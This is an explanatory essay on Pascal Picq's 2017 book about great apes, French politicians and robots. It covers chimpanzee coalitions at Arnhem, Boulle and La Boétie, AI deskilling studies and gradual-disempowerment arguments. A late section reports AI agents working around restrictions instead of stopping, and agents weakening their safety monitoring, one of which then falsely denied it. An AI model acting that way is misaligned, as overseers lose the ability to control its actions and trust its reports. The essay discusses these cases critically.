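# Pascal Picq's "Qui va prendre le pouvoir?" (2017): apes, politicians and robots

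## What is the book, and what question does it ask?

In *Qui va prendre le pouvoir? Les grands singes, les hommes politiques ou les robots* (2017), the French palaeoanthropologist Pascal Picq asks whether great apes, politicians or robots will take power. He answers that people will hand power to robots if they let machines do their work and thinking, but that robots will not seize it.

The apes in the title (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, the closest living relatives of humans) are not serious candidates to take power. Picq's first sentence flatly predicts that they will have disappeared by 2050, as quoted in *M. Picq fait de la prospective*, a hostile review by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective that campaigns against industrial technology. On p. 322 he is a little more careful, saying that they will have disappeared from the wild and that the last of them will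 live in whatever forests people have left standing or, more probably, in zoos.

Picq's central question, stated on p. 13, is how people can learn to live with the new artificial intelligences in a way that secures a better future for humanity. This differs from the question in the title, which suggests a contest. Picq assumes by this point that the machines are here to stay, and leaves open only the terms on which people will live with them.

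Picq treats the apes as teachers. He asks how people who cannot understand the intelligence of chimpanzees and bonobos will cope with increasingly autonomous artificial intelligences, and he calls this the anthropological basis of his essay (p. 321). He also plays on the initials *IA*, which in French can stand for *intelligence artificielle* or *intelligence animale*. On p. 239 he reverses the letters to *AI*, for *intelligence augmentée*, which he calls our only chance. By this he means machines that extend human thinking instead of replacing it.

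The inference that watching chimpanzees would help people understand algorithms is shaky. Humans can understand chimpanzees partly because the two species share an ancestor, and a computer program shares no ancestor with either. Picq's point about vanity is better and doesn't depend on this inference. He thinks that people refuse to see social and political intelligence in apes, and fail to prepare for intelligent machines, for the same "imbecile" reasons.

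### Picq's career

Picq, born in 1954, studied theoretical physics and prehistoric archaeology at the same time at two Paris universities, then took a doctorate in palaeontology, according to Hominides' *Pascal PICQ*, a profile on a French website about human origins. He did postdoctoral work at Duke University Medical Center in the United States and stayed on as a research associate and anatomy instructor. He studies the skulls of humans, their ancestors and the great apes to learn what each feature was for and how natural and sexual selection shaped it. At the Collège de France, a Paris research institution that gives public lectures, he worked with Yves Coppens, who co-discovered the fossil Lucy.

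Picq was a lecturer there, though his publisher, the Paris house Odile Jacob, has confused his rank. Its English page for *Who will take power?* (2017) calls him both a lecturer and the holder of the chair of palaeoanthropology and prehistory. Its page for the book's forerunner, *Is Man a Political Ape?* (2011), calls him a senior lecturer in that chair, and Pièces et main d'œuvre also gives his post as *maître de conférences*, the French grade of lecturer.

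Picq is far better known for his popular books. Hominides lists dozens, including *Lucy et l'obscurantisme* (2007), several introductions to prehistory for children, and *Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise* ("A palaeoanthropologist in the company"). He has also campaigned for the protection of great apes and against medical experiments on primates.

A 2001 radio interview, which Hominides reproduces, shows how Picq connects fossils to politics. Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos had a last common ancestor in Africa six or seven million years ago. Picq said that over the previous thirty years, observers had found a series of supposedly human traits in chimpanzees: walking on two legs, tool use, hunting, food sharing, laughter and empathy. He thinks it more likely that both lines inherited these traits from the common ancestor than that each acquired them separately. If the same reasoning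 holds for alliances and betrayals, politics is older than humanity, and a chimpanzee colony is a reasonable place to study it.

The profile mentions no work in computing, though, and no field study of living apes. When Picq writes about ape behaviour, he relies on people such as Jane Goodall, Dian Fossey and Frans de Waal, all of whom Pièces et main d'œuvre finds among his references. On machines, he relies on the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. He may still be right, but his expertise on skulls does not extend to robots.

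### Publication and contents

Odile Jacob gives the publication date as 10 May 2017, three days after Emmanuel Macron beat Marine Le Pen in the second round of the French presidential election. The book cost €22.90. Pièces et main d'œuvre lists it at 336 pages, and the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, a French political journal whose reviewer liked it, lists it at 330.

The book has three parts. The first, *Les singes et les affaires humaines* ("Monkeys and human affairs"), portrays twelve monkeys and apes, including the baboon, the macaque and the orangutan. The second, *Machiavel chez les chimpanzés* ("Machiavelli among the chimpanzees"), compares chimpanzees with French presidents. The last, *De la planète des singes à la planète des robots* ("From the planet of the apes to the planet of the robots"), deals with automation, artificial intelligence and *ubérisation*, the replacement of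 salaried jobs with work arranged through online platforms.

Picq wrote with the campaign in view, and he thought the candidates were neglecting the main issue. On p. 305 he asks whether the current political debates address how societies adapt to changes of their own making, and answers no. His only evidence is that a conference on *ubérisation*, which he was to open in a room at the National Assembly on 25 January 2017, was cancelled because of problems with the building's security. He admits that some of the speakers, himself included, should have checked that they had registered. This is thin evidence. The complaint is also unfair if it covers automation, because the Socialist candidate that spring, Benoît Hamon, ran on a universal income and a tax on robots.

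Odile Jacob's English page for the book seems to describe a different one. It presents a history of progress in seven periods, from *Homo erectus* to "improved man", and an inquiry into the foundations of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human bodies and minds through technology. Apart from the title, the description does not mention apes, politicians or robots. The publisher's author page, *Pascal Picq*, describes transhumanism as "at the core of this book" and compares the book to Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*.

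Transhumanism comes up on pp. 280–281, where Picq mentions the projects of Singularity University in California and two science-fiction films about elites who live for ever, but it seems very unlikely to be the book's core. Pièces et main d'œuvre published a manifesto against transhumanism in the same month as its review of the book, and is unlikely to have ignored a seven-stage history leading up to it. The reviewer in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire does not use the word. The English description fits a later book by Picq much better. *Le nouvel âge de l'humanité* (2018), from a different publisher, goes from the Palaeolithic through the Neolithic, the ages of metal and the industrial revolutions to the digital age, and its subtitle mentions the challenges of transhumanism. Odile Jacob's text may have belonged to an earlier plan for the 2017 book, but this is a guess.

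The two reviews are safer guides to the book's contents, since their writers describe it similarly despite disagreeing about its merits. Pièces et main d'œuvre quotes at length and with page numbers, but it chose the passages to mock them. It quotes nothing between p. 13 and p. 239, so the ape portraits appear only in a few scornful sentences of summary. The Revue Politique et Parlementaire gives no page numbers, and some of its quotations sound like Picq explaining his aims in an interview, which makes them good evidence of his views but weaker evidence of what the book says.

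### What "robots" meant in 2017

Picq uses the word "robot" loosely. On p. 274 he lists machines that have already invaded daily life, most of which have no body: online banking and tax forms, automatic tills, automated financial trading, autopilots, satellite navigation "qui nous mènent n'importe où" (it takes us just anywhere), telephone menus and speed cameras. On p. 278 he adds a newer group: *cobots*, which work beside people; *chatbots*, which are conversational programs; and *sobots*, social robots that greet visitors or keep someone company. Borrowing from Brynjolfsson and McAfee, he calls this the second age of the machine.

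A reader in May 2017 would have pictured modest AI systems. A typical chatbot then was a customer-service program that matched typed requests to a limited set of prepared answers. ChatGPT came out five and a half years later. The most celebrated AI system of the time, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, but it could only play Go.

In the same passage on p. 278, Picq also says that "cognitive" machines will arrive in the near future, and he glosses the term as *intelligence artificielle forte*, strong AI. Philosophers often use "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really understand things. Picq uses it in the looser sense common in journalism and business, for a machine with general cognitive abilities rather than one built for a single task. He does not need the philosophers' claim for his argument, because people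 can come to depend on a machine whether or not it understands anything.

Public fears were more dramatic. Henne (2017) opened *Intelligence artificielle*, an article from *Le Monde*'s book supplement, by asking whether AI might threaten humanity more than ecological catastrophe or the atomic bomb. Several new books on the subject had just come out, and Amnesty International in Belgium offered the article to its local groups for discussion that May. According to the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Picq saw the danger in the physical and intellectual laziness that convenient machines encourage, rather than in robots like those in *Terminator*.

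### Boulle's novel and La Boétie's discourse

Picq draws that idea from two French texts written four centuries apart. The more famous is Pierre Boulle's novel *La Planète des singes* (1963), the source of the *Planet of the Apes* films. Travellers from Earth land on a planet orbiting Betelgeuse, where apes wear clothes, smoke, and hunt with guns, while humans live naked and speechless in the forest. Gorillas do the policing, orangutans hold political and religious authority, and chimpanzees do the science. Late in the story, one of the travellers, the journalist Ulysse Mérou, learns how this happened when an unconscious human subject in a laboratory recites the fall of human civilisation from a kind of inherited memory. People had tamed apes and made them servants. The apes learned to talk, while their masters grew mentally lazy. Then the apes took over the houses, drove the humans into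 camps outside the cities, and attacked the last camp. Mérou escapes and flies home, where a gorilla officer meets him on the landing field.

The servants in that account are apes. Margherita Nasi's July 2017 *Le Monde* article on Picq's book, excerpted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, retells the story with machines producing everything people need and domesticated apes providing the services. Pièces et main d'œuvre likewise counts robots among the slaves in Boulle's world. The machines make the novel a closer match for Picq's argument. He uses "planet of the apes syndrome" to describe the condition of a society that loses control because others do its physical and mental work, and on p. 239 he warns of a modern form, the planet of the robots. Pièces et main d'œuvre points out that the theme is much older than Boulle. Greek and Roman writers blamed soft living for the ruin of whole peoples, and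 in Clifford Simak's *City* (1952) dogs take over from a listless humanity.

Picq takes only half of Boulle's plot. The apes in the novel finish the job by force. Robots, Picq says in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, will not take power as the apes did: "c'est nous qui allons le leur donner. Passivement." (We are the ones who will give it to them, passively.)

Picq calls this voluntary servitude, a term he takes from Étienne de La Boétie, a friend of Montaigne's. La Boétie wrote the *Discours de la servitude volontaire* as a very young man, probably in the early 1550s, and it was published clandestinely in 1577, after his death. He wanted to know why so many people obey one tyrant. He argues that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. Fear does not explain why they give it, since they vastly outnumber him. They do so out of habit, because they grew up in servitude and know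 nothing else, and because enough of them profit from the arrangement to keep it going. La Boétie concludes that people can bring down a tyrant without fighting him if they stop serving him.

Picq draws on La Boétie and Boulle because both put the cause of subjection in the people who end up subjected. They differ on whether it can be undone. La Boétie's subjects keep their strength and their wits, so they can withdraw their consent whenever they choose. Boulle's humans have let their minds go, and by the time the apes move into the houses, no one is left who could organise a refusal. When people need to act on Picq's warning depends on which case their reliance on machines resembles more. If it is a habit, they can drop it when they see the harm, but if it destroys the abilities they would need to do without the machines, they have to act before the harm is plain.

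## What does Picq say apes reveal about political leaders?

In remarks quoted in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Picq calls the chimpanzee "l'autre animal politique au sens d'Aristote" (the other political animal in Aristotle's sense). Chimpanzees struggle for influence, form coalitions against rivals and betray their allies. He also finds human types among them: the cheat, the magnanimous leader and the tyrant.

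Picq thinks the level of French political debate has dropped badly in recent years. He argues that when politicians' speech no longer offers a programme or any hope, only their behaviour remains, and that people who do politics without language are doing it as chimpanzees do.

Aristotle is an awkward authority for this. In the *Politics*, he calls humans more political than bees because humans can use speech to argue about what is just. By that standard, animals without language hardly have politics. In the *History of Animals*, he uses "political" more loosely for any animals that share a common task, but that also includes bees, wasps, ants and cranes.

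The Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal, on whose work Picq relies, offers a more useful definition. In *At least Nixon kept his nuts* (1998), he borrows the political scientist Harold Lasswell's formula that politics settles "who gets what, when, and how". Chimpanzees plainly engage in politics by that definition. Another political scientist, Glendon Schubert, wanted to reserve the word for groups of more than a hundred members without kinship ties, which excludes most social animals. De Waal sees this as one more case of people changing a definition to exclude apes. He may be right, but Lasswell's definition is broad enough to cover a family sharing a cake, so calling chimpanzees political tells us very little. The harder question is how much of politicians' behaviour chimpanzees share.

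### The ape portraits and the presidents

Picq began this comparison in *L'homme est-il un grand singe politique ?* (2011), published five months before a presidential election. The book opens with a guessing game in which readers work out which well-known figure is represented by a hamadryas baboon, an orangutan, a gorilla, a bonobo or a titi monkey. It ends with a part on La Fontaine and other writers of fables.

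The twelve portraits in the 2017 book belong to the same genre. Pièces et main d'œuvre calls them clichés, full of anecdotes and human projections, and mockingly quotes La Fontaine's remark that he uses animals to instruct people. Picq might well accept the comparison, but a claim that chimpanzees betray their allies can be checked against evidence, which a fable doesn't need.

In the second part of the book, Picq compares chimpanzees with Giscard, Chirac, Sarkozy and Hollande. Pièces et main d'œuvre likens the result to a cabaret act and reports that Picq gives the name "École Néotropicale d'Acrobatie" to the École nationale d'administration, the civil-service school that trained three of the four presidents.

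Picq draws a more detailed comparison in the 2011 book, where he says that before the 2007 election Sarkozy treated President Chirac just as a male chimpanzee who wants the top rank treats the dominant male. The chimpanzee first builds friendships by grooming others and sharing food with them. When someone threatens him, he holds out an open palm to ask a friend for help. If he can count on that help, he greets the dominant male less and less respectfully, and then starts to provoke him. This takes months, during which he also has to reassure the rest of the group, especially the females.

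Sarkozy's rise does fit the sequence, since he served in Chirac's governments while openly preparing to succeed him. But he took over Chirac's party in 2004 by winning a vote of its members, and chimpanzees have no such votes. Picq also asked who would stand by Sarkozy at the next election, and added that he knew what chimpanzees would do. Sarkozy's party stood by him in 2012, but the voters removed him from office.

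### Yeroen, Luit and Nikkie

The best evidence for chimpanzee politics comes from Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, where a colony lived on an island of nearly a hectare and spent the winters in a heated hall. De Waal made three of its males famous in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). Their rivalry ended in a killing, which he described in *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* (1986).

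A chimpanzee signals its lower rank to a superior by giving a panting grunt, lowering its body and looking up. In any pair, only the subordinate greets the other this way, so observers can use the greeting to work out the formal hierarchy.

In 1976 Yeroen, the oldest male, was the top male. That summer the second male, Luit, stopped greeting him and began to challenge him with noisy displays. All the adult females took Yeroen's side. Nikkie, a much younger male, helped Luit by confronting those females, though he never attacked Yeroen. After several months Yeroen gave in and greeted Luit, and later he greeted Nikkie too.

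In *Les chimpanzés*, an article that uses de Waal's and Jane Goodall's observations as a model of political patronage, Servais (1993) reports that Luit sided with the weaker party in 85 per cent of cases as alpha male. Almost all the females became loyal to him. He was stronger than Yeroen and at least as strong as Nikkie, but he could not beat both together. After about a year they combined against him, and Nikkie became alpha male.

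De Waal explains Luit's fall with the paradox that "strength is weakness", which comes from balance-of-power theory. When three rivals compete and none can defeat the other two together, a weaker rival gets little for helping the strongest, who will try to keep the gains for himself. The two weaker rivals therefore tend to join forces, since together they can beat him and share the gains.

Yeroen gained a lot from the arrangement. He was too old to win back the top rank, but Nikkie could not hold it without him. According to Servais, other members of the colony greeted Yeroen three times as often as they greeted Nikkie. In Nikkie's first year in the top rank, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either of his rivals, because he called on Luit for help when Nikkie approached a female and on Nikkie when Luit did. The National Academy of Sciences' *Frans B. M. de Waal* (2025), a memoir of the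 primatologist, likens Yeroen to a senior statesman who held the most power without being the alpha male.

The deal broke down over sex. Late in 1978 Luit and Nikkie each stopped helping Yeroen against the other, and Yeroen's share of the matings fell. On 4 July 1980 Luit started to climb a tree towards a fertile female. Yeroen screamed and held out his hand to Nikkie. Nikkie walked away, and Yeroen jumped on him from behind and bit him in the back. Two days later Yeroen and Nikkie fought in the males' night cage, and both were badly bitten. Luit, who had one scratch, became alpha male without winning a fight. He seemed very nervous, and he had only one of the 19 matings observers recorded over the next ten weeks.

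During the night of 12 to 13 September, Luit lost several toes and both testicles in another fight. He died the following evening, after surgery. A month later Yeroen was greeting Nikkie again. The renewed alliance lasted until 1984, when Yeroen joined the fourth male, Dandy, against Nikkie, who drowned while trying to jump off the island.

### Chimpanzee rank and elected office

Nobody saw Luit's last fight. De Waal inferred that Nikkie and Yeroen had attacked him together, since Nikkie had no injuries and Yeroen had only superficial ones. He thought the killing had much in common with political murder, but wrote that it was impossible to know whether the two males meant to get rid of a rival or lashed out in frustration at their loss of status.

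Picq shows no such doubt. In the 2011 book he heads his account "Meurtre prémédité à Arnhem" (premeditated murder at Arnhem) and describes the motive as political. He supports this with an attack he saw about fifteen years after de Waal's observations, while filming the next generation at Arnhem. As soon as a keeper opened the cage of Ayo, the second-ranking male, the top males rushed out of the half-dark and beat him. A keeper with a fire hose and a charge by the females saved him. Two weeks later Ayo returned to the group, heard the males' threatening cries, ran into the canal and drowned. Picq concludes that the attack was concerted and premeditated, and even that Ayo had got himself locked up alone the night before to avoid his rivals. However, Picq had only just arrived at the zoo and pieced together the motives afterwards.

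Captivity also matters, because in the wild a male in Luit's position might have kept away from the others. De Waal doesn't think crowding explains the killing, since the males had slept in those cages for nearly 800 nights without fighting, but he accepts that the cages made it possible. Not all chimpanzee alliances work like this one. At Gombe in Tanzania, Goodall watched a male called Figan rise with the help of his brother Faben, who had a paralysed arm and posed no threat to him. Figan held real power as well as the top rank, and Faben got easier access to females in return.

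The logic of three rivals carries over best to human politics. In a parliament of 100 seats where three parties hold 40, 35 and 25, the two smaller parties can govern without the largest, and the smallest can demand a lot in return for its support. The chimpanzee Yeroen was in a similar position to the smallest party.

Much else in chimpanzee politics does not carry over to human politics. At Arnhem the females backed Yeroen in 1976 and Luit in 1977, and both lost. In an election both would have won, because most of the colony was behind them. Servais also points out that greetings represent power among chimpanzees but do not secure it, which is why Nikkie could hold the top rank and command so little respect. A French president's rank comes with legal powers and a fixed term. When Emmanuel Macron, François Hollande's economy minister, resigned in 2016 and ran for Hollande's job, it looked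 a good deal like chimpanzee politics. Yet Hollande, who did not stand again, remained president until May 2017, whereas Yeroen brought Nikkie down in a night.

*Pouvoir, alliances et politique*, a survey of alliances among primates, suggests that this difference arose because humans depend on resources and techniques more than any other species does. Power among other primates is mostly coercive, but this dependence seems to have been the key to human forms of power that do not rest on force.

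### The dispute over anthropomorphism

French-speaking scholars were arguing about such comparisons long before Picq's 2017 book. Servais distinguishes two ways of reading humans into apes. The benign kind is in the vocabulary, as when an observer calls one chimpanzee the intellectual of the group, and readers can see the label and discount it. The malign kind is hidden in the design of research that looks objective. Servais's example is the American primatologist Robert Yerkes, who believed that chimpanzees naturally lived in families, housed them that way, and took their apparent contentment as proof that the family was natural for humans. She adds that people can find some primate species to make any political system look natural.

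Picq's talk of cheats and tyrants is mostly harmless, because the labels are obvious. Servais's warning about the word "strategy" is more of a problem for him. The word usually describes behaviour that looks clever in hindsight, and she thinks it is dangerous to treat such behaviour as a conscious plan, as Picq does in his account of Ayo.

In *Le complexe des trois singes*, the philosopher Étienne Bimbenet (2012) objects to the comparison because human politics is more than a struggle for power. Politicians offer voters a programme, defend it as legitimate, and never present themselves as simply wanting to dominate. A cynic may call this a sham, but he still has to explain why politicians keep it up. De Waal likes to say that academic conferences can turn into brawls. Bimbenet replies that professors rarely fight with their fists and have to win by defending a thesis.

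This objection is stronger against de Waal than against Picq, who says only that politics sinks to the chimpanzees' level when programmes disappear. But Picq then has to show that they have disappeared, and voters can still hold a leader to a dull or dishonest programme.

De Waal's defence is that when closely related species act alike, their behaviour probably has the same causes. In a recollection on Emory University's website, he writes that one explanation for both species is simpler than two. This is a reasonable rule, and it resembles Picq's own argument that humans and chimpanzees inherited their common traits from a shared ancestor. It works less well for coalitions. Political parties did not inherit their behaviour from apes, and they gang up on the strongest party because together they can outnumber it. The same incentive could have produced the same behaviour among the chimpanzees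 at Arnhem and in parliaments, even without a common inheritance.

De Waal also recalls that the French publisher of *Chimpanzee Politics* put a chimpanzee between Mitterrand and Chirac on the cover. He disliked the joke because he had written the book to instil respect for apes. Picq wants readers to respect apes too, but he often jokes about politicians by comparing them to apes.

### Which primates?

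Chimpanzees are no closer to humans than bonobos are, and female bonobos often win conflicts with males. In *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) used 253 studies of 121 primate species to find out which sex wins conflicts between males and females. They had data on the outcomes for 151 populations.

| Outcome of contests between the sexes | Populations | Share |
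|---|---|---|
| Females win more than 90% | 20 | 13% |
| Males win more than 90% | 25 | 17% |
| Neither sex wins that often | 106 | 70% |

Female bonobos won between 48 and 79 per cent of contests, depending on the population. If Picq had built the second part of his book around them, the struggles of three big males would have looked much less like the natural basis of politics.

The 70 per cent does not mean equality, though. In group-living species, females won only 18 per cent of contests on average, and strict male dominance occurs mainly among the great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the primate branch that includes humans. Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023), in *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power*, likewise found that societies where males hold more power are the most common kind among primates. Chimpanzees are therefore not an odd choice. But Huchard and colleagues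 think power between the sexes among human ancestors was probably only moderately biased, if at all, and a chimpanzee colony is a poor guide to such a balance.

### Will the apes be gone by 2050?

On p. 322 Picq limits his prediction for 2050 to the wild but extends it to many more species. He says the great apes "et les autres singes", which includes monkeys, will "certainly" be gone. He allows for a few survivors in the last forests, although these are surely wild too.

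The main scientific review of the time does not support this. In January 2017 Alejandro Estrada and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that about 60 per cent of primate species were threatened with extinction and about 75 per cent had declining populations. Those figures are terrible, but about 40 per cent of species were not threatened, and rhesus macaques thrive in Indian cities.

Picq is closer to the truth about the great apes alone, but still too sweeping. In 2018 Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated that western equatorial Africa had about 360,000 gorillas in 2013 and was losing 2.7 per cent of them a year. At that rate, about 130,000 would be left in 2050. The Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra, which scientists recognised as a separate species a few months after Picq's book appeared, numbers fewer than 800 and could easily be extinct by then.

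### Politicians and technological change

On p. 304 Picq complains that politicians meet today's challenges with the politics of another time. Drawing on Darwin, he argues that people live on adaptations to past conditions, and that what made them successful may not be enough in a world they have since changed. On p. 308 he adds that human societies detest change and that French governments of both left and right have treated researchers and entrepreneurs badly.

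Picq's example is the cancelled conference at the National Assembly on 25 January 2017. He is indignant that an identity document gets a traveller past the border police but not into the people's assembly, which he calls a sanctuary of security paranoia (p. 306). But France had been under a state of emergency since the Paris attacks of November 2015, and turning away unregistered visitors doesn't show a fear of new technology. The government had also launched France IA, a national plan for artificial intelligence, five days earlier.

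Picq's case against the election campaign is stronger. On the day of his cancelled conference, the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* reported that the wife of François Fillon, the conservative candidate, had been paid as a parliamentary assistant but that it could find no trace of her work. The affair dominated the campaign for weeks, and for much of that time voters heard more about a candidate's behaviour than about anyone's programme. Still, Benoît Hamon, the Socialist who proposed a tax on robots, won only about 6 per cent of the vote in the first round. He lost support for other reasons too, but his result suggests that many voters also had little interest in automation.

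## Why does Picq think people will give power to machines, and is he right?

Picq's argument has four steps:

1. Machines supply the goods and services that people need.
2. Life becomes so easy that people stop exercising their bodies and minds.
3. People lose the ability to do without the machines.
4. The machines end up in control, although they never seized it.

This is the planet of the apes syndrome. In *Are machines, like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?*, a 2018 interview with the French software company Dassault Systèmes, Picq warned that if machines replace people's abilities, "humankind's days will be numbered".

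His remedy on p. 239, augmented intelligence, therefore depends on distinguishing machines that extend an ability from those that replace it. This is hard because one machine can do both. Satellite navigation, for example, extends a driver's ability to find a street but replaces the ability to read a map. In the same interview, Picq rejects the transhumanist plan to augment people with technological devices, so by augmented intelligence he does not mean implants. The difference must then lie in how people use the machine, which researchers have begun to test.

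### Does ease destroy ability?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills through using AI comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres, who averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. It switched on automatically only on some dates, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined unaided.

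A drop of a fifth would be alarming if the AI caused it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a busier schedule or some other change in the patients could still explain part of both drops. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study and calls it an early signal.

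*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards, while the seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Both changes were within the range of chance, but the less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the final period, which could hide a loss.

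Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors are less like Boulle's humans than like La Boétie's subjects, who could still refuse.

People who have yet to learn a skill seem to be more at risk. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain chat version of GPT-4, and some had a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

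Pupils with plain GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the book group in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam. GPT-4's mistakes do not seem to explain the worse exam results. The plain version got only about half the problems right, but its errors of logic, the more common kind, made no clear difference to exam results. The researchers think pupils used it as a crutch, and the most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Pupils with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned any less than the others.

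In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied whether people give up, which is closer to Picq's laziness. In the second of their three experiments, American adults practised fractions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then did three problems alone. The group that had practised with AI access solved 71 per cent of these, against 77 per cent for the rest. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be chance.

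The poorer results came mostly from the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent, while people who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the answer-seekers may have been less motivated to begin with, although they had done about as well as the others on a pretest. Participants also received the same pay whether they tried or not, and there was no penalty for skipping a fraction problem.

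Picq's distinction therefore has some support, because GPT-4 did harm when it gave answers but little or none when it gave hints. However, pupils who got hints learned no more than pupils with textbooks, so the AI augmented their practice without improving their ability. Picq is also right about the temptation, since most of Liu's participants with AI used it to get the answer directly.

### From lost skill to lost power

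Losing a skill is very different from losing power. Most people in France cannot grow their own food or repair a lift, but farmers and lift engineers do not rule the country. Whatever effect the Polish AI had on the doctors' skills, people decided when to turn it on. Picq conflates the two kinds of loss in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, where he says that idle people will put themselves in a state of "esclavagisme, de dépendance" (slavery, dependence).

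*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end human control, distinguishes delegating decisions from losing power. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both real influence and every realistic way of getting it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, likewise does not count deferring to an AI as a loss of power in itself. Losing a skill starts to threaten people's power when nobody can still check the machine's work, or when switching it off would do too much harm.

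La Boétie also blamed more than laziness. In *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, the philosopher Thierry Ménissier (2021) finds five causes of servitude in the *Discours*: habit, a lack of critical thought among isolated people, a taste for pleasure, credulity, and a chain of petty tyrants who gain by serving the big one. He applies them to online life, where platforms seek as much of their users' attention, and offer as much comfort, as possible. Picq's version relies mainly on the taste for pleasure and treats it as a weakness of character, although companies work hard to encourage it.

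In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a better account of how people could lose power without a takeover. It reaches much the same conclusion as Picq without assuming that people are lazy. Governments and businesses respond to people largely because they depend on people's work and support. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals.

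*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarises the outcome of this one: people no longer matter to economic decisions, AI-generated content reshapes culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy without democratic participation. Daily exercise and reading philosophy would not prevent this.

Mental exercise could even put them at a disadvantage. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with colleagues who have AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Someone who works through a problem to stay in practice may then lose the job to someone who lets an assistant solve it.

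This is a forecast, and nobody has observed the whole process. The nearest comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that these states have little reason to look after their citizens because they do not need the citizens' labour. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the last two. A Saudi who lives comfortably but cannot vote the government out illustrates lost power better than a poor one does. Norway is the counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, similarly argues that people will keep the vote and the power to regulate AI. That may be enough if people use those powers while governments still need their citizens.

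Picq comes close to Kulveit's argument when he writes, in a passage on p. 321 quoted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, that connected objects have plunged people into a Darwinian digital space that "échappe de plus en plus à notre contrôle" (is increasingly escaping our control). This argument is different from the one about laziness, and stronger, because competition could make even energetic people lose control.

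It also makes his remedy look less complete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research that Kulveit and colleagues want done. The first item is how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, so Picq's 2017 answer was still a research question eight years later.

### Agents that get round restrictions

Picq dismisses the *Terminator* scenario, in which machines turn on people. This was reasonable enough for the automatic tills and chatbots on his list. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, but they do not always stay within their limits. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The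 same month OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

In these cases, the agents were working on tasks people had given them, not seizing power. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI said its agents might only have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation.

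But nobody had handed over control passively either. OpenAI had set up the monitoring to keep control, and its agents weakened that monitoring. Picq contrasts robots that take power with people who give it away, which leaves out an agent that gets past a safeguard to finish its job. Such cases also make deskilling more serious, because people who can no longer judge an agent's work have to rely on the monitoring.

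### Apes, behaviourists and the black box

Picq's other argument is that people who deny the intelligence of apes will be helpless before artificial intelligence. This argument need not depend on shared ancestry. In the Dassault Systèmes interview he makes a better comparison, between the methods used to study animal intelligence and AI. Some fifty years earlier, he says, behaviourists studied animal intelligence without considering what went on in the brain. Then cognitive science opened this "black box". He sees a similar trend in AI, and notes that Cédric Villani's 2018 report to the French government recommended opening AI's black box too.

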